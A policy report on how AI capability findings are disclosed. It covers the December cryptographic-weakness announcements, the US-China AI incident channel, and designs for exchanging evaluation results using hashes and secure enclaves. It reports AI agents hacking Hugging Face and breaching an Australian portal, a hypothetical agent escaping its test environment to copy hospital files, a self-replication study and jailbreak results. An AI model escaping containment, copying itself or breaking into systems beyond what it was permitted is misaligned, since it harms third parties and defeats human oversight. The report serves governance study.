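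Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up part of the confusion on Thursday by telling journalists that the discovery concerned different algorithms, which were in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Monday's research. He called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

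On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld the exact dates and methods of the discoveries.

The four audiences learned different amounts.

| Audience | What it learned | What remained unknown to it or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
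| US government | The weaknesses, before the public heard of them | How much of the method the companies handed over |
| Britain, an ally | Enough, through classified channels, to call the finding new and valid | Whether the NCSC received the full attack or tested it |
| The public | That some cryptography in use has a mathematical weakness, and that switching to post-quantum standards avoids it | Which algorithms, and whether the weakness dents or breaks them |
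| Rival companies and states | The same facts as the public, plus a reason to start their own search | The methods and the dates |

The companies did not say whether they had shown each other their findings or whether they had found the same weakness. They knew enough to write a joint statement, but each may have given the details only to the government. If so, this was closer to two separate reports to a trusted third party than to an exchange between rivals.

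### How much the British confirmation adds

The NCSC is the only foreign government body known to have vouched for the finding. Its support is some evidence for the finding, because Britain uses the same cryptography and would have little reason to alarm its own public needlessly. But the NCSC heard of the discovery from the NSA, and Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had reached its judgement. He referred reporters to the Americans for questions about who had made the discovery. A sceptical government in Beijing could reasonably treat the American and British statements as a single source.

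Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack that weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing them did little harm. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running the code, as Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, whereas a subtler speed-up like the one on AES needs expert review. In December, the companies gave outsiders nothing to run or review, although techniques exist for proving a finding without revealing it.

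People can also learn from what the better-informed do. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems are due to switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain a matter for national security. The companies may be able to move faster than a whole country, or may expect foreign spies to target them. Either way, an agency that expected the attack to become cheap within months would probably have changed its dates.

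In the absence of information, rumours spread that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026). Bitcoin fell sharply. The coordinated statements on Saturday were partly meant to calm the reaction.

### What a rival can work out

The companies withheld their methods, but the public facts still make a search much easier. A rival laboratory could reason as follows:

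- The weakness is in the mathematics, so looking for mistakes in particular programs would waste time.
- It affects algorithms in current use, which rules out experimental schemes.
- It does not affect the US post-quantum standards, and switching to them avoids it. Those standards mainly replace public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret or sign a message. This points towards public-key systems and away from ciphers such as AES.
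- The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a public-key standard used in online finance, according to the news site Bloomingbit. That leaves the other main family, elliptic curves, as well as shorter RSA keys and the possibility that RSA-2048 is weaker than people thought but not broken.

None of this identifies the algorithm. The companies have not said whether elliptic curves are affected, and a rival that assumed they were could lose months. But reassuring the public also gives rivals some guidance, because they can rule out anything the companies say is safe.

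A hypothetical example shows which part of the news helps a rival most. The rival has 12 candidate systems, and its model needs a month to search each one. Before the announcement, the rival thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that at least one of the 12 has a weakness its model can find. It would expect to spend almost a year on a search that will probably fail.

Now it learns only that one of the 12 has such a weakness. Searching them in random order will take six and a half months on average. If it also learns that eight of the 12 are safe, the average falls to two and a half months. Ruling out the eight saves four months, but knowing that a weakness exists makes the search worthwhile when it wasn't before. The case is stronger because two companies succeeded separately, which makes a lucky accident less likely.

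The example assumes that the rival's model is as capable as the ones that made the discovery, which may not be true. This possible gap may be one reason the companies withheld their exact timelines. A rival could use a date to work out which generation of model was strong enough to make the discovery, and so how far behind its own models were.

The announcement also helped defenders, arguably more than it helped rivals. Defenders did not need to know which algorithm was weak, because switching to post-quantum cryptography protects them in every case. The NCSC says about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. A warning this vague is useful only when such a general remedy exists. If a company announced that a model could help design an unnamed pathogen, for example, hospitals would not know which vaccine to stock.

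### Coordinated disclosure and where it fails

Security researchers handle dangerous findings through a process called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the maker prepares and publishes a repair, often with a deadline of about 90 days. Once users have had a chance to protect themselves, the finder can explain the flaw in full so that others can check the work and learn from it.

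*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this routine to AI models with abilities that could seriously threaten public safety. Developers and independent researchers would report such an ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", such as agencies and companies that can prepare for the danger, before the public heard of it. In one example, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

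The events of December followed this plan fairly closely. The companies found something while testing unreleased models, told the government early and agreed with it on timing. Eight large technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, then backed the call to switch. But the companies could easily see that a weakness in the internet's cryptography was worth reporting. Many evaluation results are less clear, such as a model solving 130 of 200 hacking tasks. Experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies that fear punishment for staying silent may then report too much, while those unsure of legal protection may report too little.

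The comparison with software is imperfect even for the cryptographic weakness itself. No single maker can repair a mathematical method built into many products, and replacing it takes years, so the public heard of the problem long before everyone could be protected. Switching to a new method also cannot protect encrypted messages that a spy has already copied, if the weakness later lets someone read them.

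The models' ability to find such weaknesses is a larger problem than this particular weakness. The weakness will matter much less once everyone has switched, but the models that found it will still exist and may find others. The companies say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards do not cover other developers' models, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, nobody can recall the copies.

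The finder of a software flaw can keep it secret until the repair is ready and then publish, but keeping a capability secret only gives defenders time until someone else develops it, and nobody knows when that will be. Defenders have to use that time to make the capability less harmful, by replacing old cryptography or fixing other weak points. Even after they finish, publishing the method could help someone build a model that finds the next weakness, so it may never be safe for the companies to explain how they developed the capability.

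O'Brien and colleagues also designed their system for one country. A coordinator in Washington can choose to brief London, as the NSA did, but it has no duty to warn a rival country whose banks may use the same cryptography. Developers in that country would be unlikely to report their own findings to the coordinator, because the US government's code-breaking agency could use an unrepaired weakness against them.

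## The United States and China: the 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Because China does not belong to the network of national AI institutes, the talks are the most likely official route for the two countries to compare how they test their models. By early December, they had disclosed very little about how the talks or the channel would work.

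### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent provided much of the American side's detail on AI. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations in Beijing discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. They also discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

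Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations that were mainly about trade.

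Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and both governments then announced an agreement. The White House published its version in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI alongside the one from China's State Council. The two passages nearly match. Both establish a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November. They also provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents but do not mention testing.

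The White House called the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text kept "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence".

The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an AI incident involving weapons might fall under both.

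The public plans first included testing on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that the United States expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

### Whether the two sides exchanged testing practices

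No public account of the Shenzhen meeting shows that Xi and Trump agreed to share AI test results. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article does not mention tests. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

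After returning home, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements but, in the remarks reported, did not mention the exchange of testing practices he had predicted ten days earlier.

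Officials may have exchanged documents in private. But Bessent himself had raised the expectation of an exchange and had good reason to announce one, so his silence is some evidence that none took place. In May he had also promised a protocol of best practices, which did not appear in the passages on AI that the governments published in September. The governments also agreed in September to hold a round of the dialogue in November, but the reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents and no session of technical officials.

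The agreement on military decisions is loosely worded. In one interview, Bessent said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that picks targets for a single drone would violate the first version but might comply with the second. Xinhua's article mentions human control of AI but no military agreement, so it is unclear whether Beijing would accept either version. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

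A promise of this kind is easier to make than an exchange of testing practices because neither government has to reveal anything about its models. It is also almost impossible for the other side to check, because an outside observer of a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved the software's suggestion.

### Warnings, test methods and test results

A warning about an incident, a shared test method and a shared test result give the other side quite different information, but news reports and officials often lump them together as AI "cooperation" or "safety talks".

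| | Warning of an incident | Test method | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side learns | That something has gone wrong | How to measure an ability | How strong a particular model is |
| Example | A company's AI agent has broken into a foreign bank | The tasks, prompts and number of attempts | The model solved 130 of 200 hacking tasks |
| Main risk to the sender | Blame and claims for damages | The rival uses the method to improve its own models | The rival learns how far ahead or behind it is |
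| Position in early December 2026 | Agreed in September, with no published rules | Expected by the United States, with no confirmation | Not in the published agreement |

Two governments could exchange any one of these without the others. For example, if they agreed on a set of 200 hacking tasks, each could test its own models and keep the scores to itself. Each would then have a better test but would know no more about the other's models.

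Bessent did not specify what he meant by "best practices". An American official might only advise that companies test a model before release, keep full logs and have outsiders review the results. The institutes' network has already published more than that, and anyone in Beijing can read it. The phrase could also cover elicitation techniques, which would be far more useful to a rival.

The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December do not fit the categories, because they were a test result and nothing had yet gone wrong. Chinese banks may well use some of the affected cryptography, but a channel for "incidents" gives Washington no clear reason to warn Beijing about an ability that nobody has misused. The channel as described would be used to report harm, but the most valuable warnings might come from tests, before any harm occurs.

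### What the incident channel leaves undefined

On 20 September the United States proposed a channel for incidents that could threaten national security. The September agreement refers only to "incidents", and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Two recent cases show how much the wording affects what gets reported. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. The attack was serious, but China might consider it a matter of its own security only if the agents had reached Chinese users' data or tampered with models that Chinese companies download. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. Because the victim was a third country, Washington would have nothing to report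 to Beijing under the narrowest wording, even if the agent could have done the same to a Chinese portal the next day.

A hypothetical incident shows the other gaps. An American company is testing an AI agent, which escapes its test environment on a Saturday night and starts copying files from a hospital network in Chengdu. An engineer notices on Sunday morning.

The US government cannot tell anyone else about an incident until the company reports it. Neither government has said what companies must report, or how fast. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, calls private-sector involvement a missing element. This gap is serious because the company has the logs and would usually be the first to understand what happened. Even Australia, a friendly government, learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown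 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If the company calls Washington within the hour, someone there must decide whether the breach is serious enough to report, then reach a Chinese official who is on duty on a Sunday night, understands the message and can contact the hospital. The governments have not said which agencies will staff the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

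The published agreement does not require either country to reply to an AI warning and sets no deadline. The Vienna Document requires a reply by a deadline, so Russia's silence before it invaded Ukraine was at least a visible breach. If China or the United States did not answer a warning, the other could not point to a broken rule.

Chinese officials might also doubt the warning. To the hospital, a runaway agent and an American spying operation would look much the same, and a government caught spying could use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. Including the agent's logs would make the warning more convincing, but they might reveal how the company's model works and how the company tests it. The two sides could agree in advance on a small set of facts that every warning should contain, such as when the agent escaped, which addresses it used and how to block it. Defenders in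 Chengdu would need those facts most, and they reveal little about the model.

### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok cite this as part of a patchy record. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.

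The Belgrade case closely resembles the situation an AI incident channel is meant for. The United States had harmed China by accident and wanted to explain, but Chinese leaders had political reasons not to take the call. Talking to Washington within hours might have made them look weak or too ready to accept the explanation. They could be in the same position if an American AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital.

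When American officials tried to call after the 1999 bombing, the damage was done, and an explanation could only limit the anger. A runaway AI agent, by contrast, may still be spreading when the warning arrives, so the injured side needs the information at once and loses by refusing to listen. That should make officials more willing to answer, particularly if the first contact is a written technical notice to a staffed office rather than a call between ministers. Engineers who receive the notice can block a network address without waiting for their government to decide whether to accept an apology.

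Sun argues that the channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Harjani also considers it an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. These views are compatible because a line is easy to set up, and both governments can claim credit when they announce it. The political difficulty comes later, when one of them has to admit that an American or Chinese model has caused harm.

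### Testing a rival's models without its consent

Each country already learns a good deal about the other's models without asking. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, so American testers can download them and run any test they like on their own machines. The developers do not know who is testing or what they find.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack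 them. CAISI has since tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

The DeepSeek study is useful evidence about the models it tested, though newer ones have since replaced them all. It did little to build confidence. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese official would have reason to see the study as part of the competition, even if every number in it is right.

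Chinese researchers have done the same with American open-weight models. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta, and Qwen2.5 72B, from China's Alibaba, could copy themselves. They gave each model tools for running commands on the computer where it was installed, told it to replicate itself, and left it to work without human help. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was working at the end. Llama succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen in 90 per cent.

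Those numbers show that both models could carry out a multi-step task on an open computer, but not that either would try to copy itself unprompted or could escape from a secured network. The test was possible because the models' weights were open. A model can copy itself only if its files are within reach, so the Fudan team could not have run the same test on a model it could use only through a company's website or API.

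The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese researchers can reach them mainly by paying for access. Tests done this way are weaker because the company's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and the researchers cannot retrain it to draw out more of its ability. The company can also see their questions and close their account. Some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos line, are available only to vetted users, who are unlikely to include a Chinese government laboratory.

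| | American testers of Chinese models | Chinese testers of American models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual access | Downloaded parameters | Paid access over the internet |
| Can they remove the safeguards? | Often, by retraining the model | Only by tricking the model |
| Does the developer see the tests? | No | It can |
| Can the developer stop the tests? | Not once they have a copy | Yes |
| Unreleased models | Out of reach | Out of reach |

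American companies' system cards partly make up for this difference, but readers in Beijing have to trust what the companies report, whereas American testers can check Chinese open-weight models directly.

Neither side can test the other's unreleased models, which are the most likely source of surprises. An official exchange would add little if it only repeated what each government can learn from public models. It would be worth more if it covered models still in development, but those are the models that companies and governments most want to protect.

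### The dispute over copying

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the notification system, three American agencies including the NSA accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training on a rival model's answers. The agencies said this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying Beijing had ordered it. China called the accusation "groundless".

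The dispute matters for testing because testers and copiers both send a closed model many difficult questions and save the answers. To run the hypothetical 200-task evaluation with ten attempts per task, a Chinese laboratory would collect 2,000 answers showing how an American model attacks computer systems. The laboratory might want them only for a safety report, but they would also be good training material. The American company could not tell from the traffic which use the laboratory intended, and it would block the account if it were suspicious.

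An agreed exchange could ease this problem if the developer ran the test itself and sent only the result. Unlike transcripts, a threshold report contains no answers to train on. The accusation is therefore a strong reason to withhold transcripts but a much weaker reason to withhold scores. It also gives officials in Washington a political reason to be wary of any exchange, since critics could accuse them of giving China what its companies had tried to take.

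### What each government wants from the talks

American officials worry about helping a competitor. In May Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and in November he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", though in the same essay he called for slower development and cooperation with China.

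Trump objects mainly to limits on American companies. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he endorsed "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, he also said he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress AI and would not allow them. These statements are consistent if "minimum" means a warning line and a few general promises, but much harder to reconcile if it includes a duty to report test results before a model's release.

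The Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington gave Beijing a new reason for this complaint by tightening its limits on advanced chips.

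Each side has also suspected that talk of AI danger is a trick. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their language, but the episode suggests how either might receive a worrying test result from the other. If the United States reported that a new model had become dangerous, Beijing could see the report as a boast or an excuse for new restrictions.

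The case for the talks is that some dangers threaten both countries equally. Analysts interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) named terrorist attacks that use AI and the loss of control over AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

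This argument is strongest for incident warnings. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model, and the country that receives it can limit the damage. For test methods, the balance varies. A shared way to grade answers would help both sides about equally, while a shared elicitation technique would help the side that lacked it.

Test results are the hardest information for the United States to share, because the exchange would be uneven. American testers can already evaluate many of China's best models themselves, so they would learn little from Chinese reports on those models. Chinese testers lack the same access to the best American models and would gain more from each report. Bessent said in May that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. If he was right, the lead gives the United States bargaining power,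 but it also gives American officials less reason to share results.

### Export rules on both sides

The chip rules of 16 November restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. The rules do not prevent American officials from telling Chinese officials how a model scored, but they could complicate a joint test if Chinese testers needed to rent restricted chips to run a large model.

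The US Export Administration Regulations also apply to information. Giving controlled technical information to a foreigner can count as an export, even in conversation, though published information is generally exempt. Sharing an evaluation score would seldom be a problem, but sharing a detailed method for getting a model to design a weapon or break into a network might need a licence. An American company would probably want a clear ruling before sending such a method to Beijing.

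China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

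Both countries' rules therefore restrict information passed privately between the two sides more than information that is already public. This complicates a confidential exchange of evaluation results, because the most useful material would be unpublished. The two governments could solve the problem by exempting a named group of officials and testers, but neither has announced such an exemption.

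China's draft could also change what the United States can learn about Chinese models without an exchange. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so Chinese developers may go on publishing their models much as before. If they kept their best models closed, American testers would need paid access, as Chinese testers mostly do now, and the United States would have more to gain from an exchange.

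## A possible exchange form: what to report and how to prove it

If Washington and Beijing, or two rival companies, agreed to exchange evaluation results, they would still have to decide what to put on the form and how a suspicious reader could check it. The hypothetical 200-task cyber evaluation, in which the model solved 130 tasks against a threshold of 100, is detailed enough to work through both decisions.

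### A specimen report

The form below has seven fields. Anyone can read the second column, and members of the exchange can also read the third. The developer keeps the information in the last column, except for the tasks, which stay with the people who wrote them.

| Field | Everyone | Members only | No one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Serious network intrusion by someone without expert skills | The four skills tested, with a few practice tasks | The 200 real tasks |
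| Threshold | More than 100 of 200 tasks on version 1 of the agreed test | Why the members chose 100 | |
| Result | "Above", at the next half-yearly publication | "Above", at once, and the band 101–140 | The count of 130, the result for each task, the transcripts |
| Elicitation effort | Agreed minimum effort met | Ten attempts per task, hacking tools allowed, 400 hours of staff time | The prompts and the tools |
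| Class of model | General-purpose, closed | Unreleased, in use inside the company | Name, size, design, training method |
| Date of test | Second half of 2026 | October 2026 | The exact day |
| Safeguards | Unrestricted version for vetted users only | Safeguards off during the test, monitoring for misuse after release | Known ways around the safeguards |

Elicitation is the hardest field to fill in safely, so members report how much effort they put in but not the methods they used. "Ten attempts per task" helps other members judge whether a report of "below" deserves any trust, and the form can leave out the prompts that helped raise the score from 70 to 130. Reporting effort still gives something away, because a rival that reads "400 hours of staff time" learns roughly how much work a similar result would take.

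Members see the result before the public does, so their defenders get a head start and the reporting company doesn't advertise a dangerous ability in the week it appears. This works only if no member leaks the result. Members should also file when they have nothing to report, and write "withheld" where they leave something out, so that nobody mistakes missing information for a report of zero.

By comparison, the December statement on cryptography that Anthropic published with OpenAI dates the discoveries only to "recent months" and gives no threshold or band. This vagueness is one reason readers found it hard to tell how worried to be.

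### How much each format can carry

One way to compare formats is to count the different reports a developer could file in each. A format with *n* possible reports can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Format | Possible reports | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Five bands | 5 | About 2.3 bits |
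| Whole-number percentage | 101 | About 6.7 bits |
| Score out of 50 on each of the four skills | 6,765,201 | About 22.7 bits |
| Pass or fail on each task | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

These are upper limits. If members are already 99 per cent sure that a model is above the threshold, they learn only about 0.08 bits on average from a yes-or-no report, because they nearly always get the answer they expected.

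The specimen uses the bands 0–50, 51–100, 101–140, 141–180 and 181–200. One band ends at the threshold of 100, so stating whether a score is above the threshold reveals nothing more than the band does. If the bands were equal in width, a reader who saw "above" next to the band 81–120 could work out that the score lay between 101 and 120.

Bits measure how many possibilities a report rules out, not how much harm it could do. The full list of 200 passes and failures would help an attacker very little if the tasks stayed secret, but a one-line prompt of about the same size might let a rival draw a dangerous ability out of a model it already has. Even a single bit can matter a great deal. In the hypothetical search of 12 cryptographic systems, learning that a weakness existed made the search worthwhile. Counting bits is therefore useful for comparing two versions of the same field, such as a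 band and a percentage, but it doesn't help decide whether the exchange should include that field.

### What repeated reports and averages give away

A single yes-or-no report provides little information, but regular reports from the same developer provide more. Suppose a company reports every month and its best model never gets weaker. If it reports "below" from January to August and "above" in September, members know that it crossed the threshold between the August and September tests.

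Twelve such reports carry at most 3.7 bits of information rather than 12, because the first "above" can come in any of the 12 months or not at all, which leaves only 13 possible histories. But that information is sensitive. A rival that crossed the same level in March can now put its lead at about six months. If the form has several levels, the dates also show how quickly the company's models are improving.

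Reporting twice a year obscures exactly when a model achieved a result, but it may also delay a warning by up to six months. Members could keep the half-yearly form for ordinary results and require an immediate notice only when a model reaches the top band. This would reveal the precise date only for the results that defenders most need to know about promptly.

The threshold also has to stay fixed. If a member could ask whether a score was above or below any level it chose, it could start at 100, move to 150 or 50 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. With 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, eight questions would always be enough to find the exact one.

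An average can reveal a developer's score even if it doesn't name any developer. Suppose an exchange publishes only that four developers scored 40 per cent on average, and three of them have already published their scores of 30, 35 and 45 per cent. The four scores must add up to 160, and the three known ones add up to 110, so the fourth developer scored 50 per cent.

Rounding the average helps a little. If the true average could be anything from 39.5 to 40.5, the fourth score lies between 48 and 52. Changes in membership can also reveal a score. If a fifth developer joins and the average rises from 40 to 42 while the others' scores stay the same, the total has gone from 160 to 210, so the newcomer scored 50. Even a count can reveal where every developer stands relative to a threshold, because if four of four are above it, each one is.

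Aggregation can hide one household among thousands in national statistics, but it protects frontier AI companies much less, because there are only a few of them and several publish system cards. An exchange that relied on averages would have to stop its members from publishing the same scores separately, which would make the public worse informed.

### Fixing a report before revealing it

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a statement now, keeps it secret and lets others check it later. The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a code of fixed length. The same document always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the document from its code or find a second document with the same code.

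The company could commit to its score of 65 per cent as follows:

1. It writes "65" next to a long random number, which it keeps secret.
2. It puts both through the hash function and publishes the resulting code.
3. Later it reveals the score and the random number.
4. Anyone can put them through the same function and see whether the codes match.

The random number is essential because there are only 101 possible scores. Without it, a rival could hash every score from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which code matched. A random number of 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

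Anthropic has used commitments for dangerous findings. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, most of them still unrepaired. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of some of the reports and attack programs in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, and promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic had the document in April.

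Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". A developer can likewise commit to a false score as easily as to a true one, but it can't change the score afterwards. This is useful between rivals because the side that reports second could otherwise adjust its figure in response to the first. Both sides can prevent this by publishing hashes of their scores on Monday, for example, and revealing the scores on Tuesday.

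Members would need a rule that each developer publish exactly one code for each test. Otherwise, a developer could publish 101 codes, one for every possible score, and later open whichever suited it. A developer might still refuse to open its code after reading the other side's score, but everyone would see that it had refused.

Commitments can cover more than scores. A hash of the model's parameters identifies which model was tested, and a hash of the 200 tasks shows later that the testers didn't swap in easier or harder ones.

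### Tests inside secure hardware

To prove a score is true, someone has to run the test in a way both sides trust. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the testers don't want to reveal questions the developer could train it on.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything it works on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a hash of the software it is running, and outsiders can compare that signed hash with the software they expect, a check called attestation. A test could then run like this:

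1. The two sides agree on a program that gives the model the tasks, grades the answers, outputs only "above" or "below", and erases everything else.
2. They start the program in an enclave, and each side checks the signed hash.
3. The developer sends the model and the testers send the tasks, both encrypted.
4. The program runs and releases the agreed result.

A University of Cambridge team built a working version in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), running three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, inside Amazon's secure enclaves. The enclaves could not use graphics chips, which normally run AI models, so the model produced about two tokens (words or pieces of words) a second instead of 202. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but its listed prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply about 48 times. The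 21.7 figure fits the run on the same type of processor without an enclave.

The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the team used a compressed copy. The copy answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A gap that size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A developer that wanted a low score could use the memory limit as an excuse to submit the weaker copy.

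By August 2026 the hardware had improved enough for a test with real secrets on both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The questions covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other subjects, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI institute then ran its own secret questions about harmful content. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software used to coordinate the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the model's parameters, and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

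The trial used one Nvidia graphics chip with a built-in enclave. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 per cent for the enclave's overhead, so the slowdown was no longer a serious obstacle. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The trial was a considerable advance on an attempt two years earlier, in 2024, when OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic used an old public model and five sample questions.

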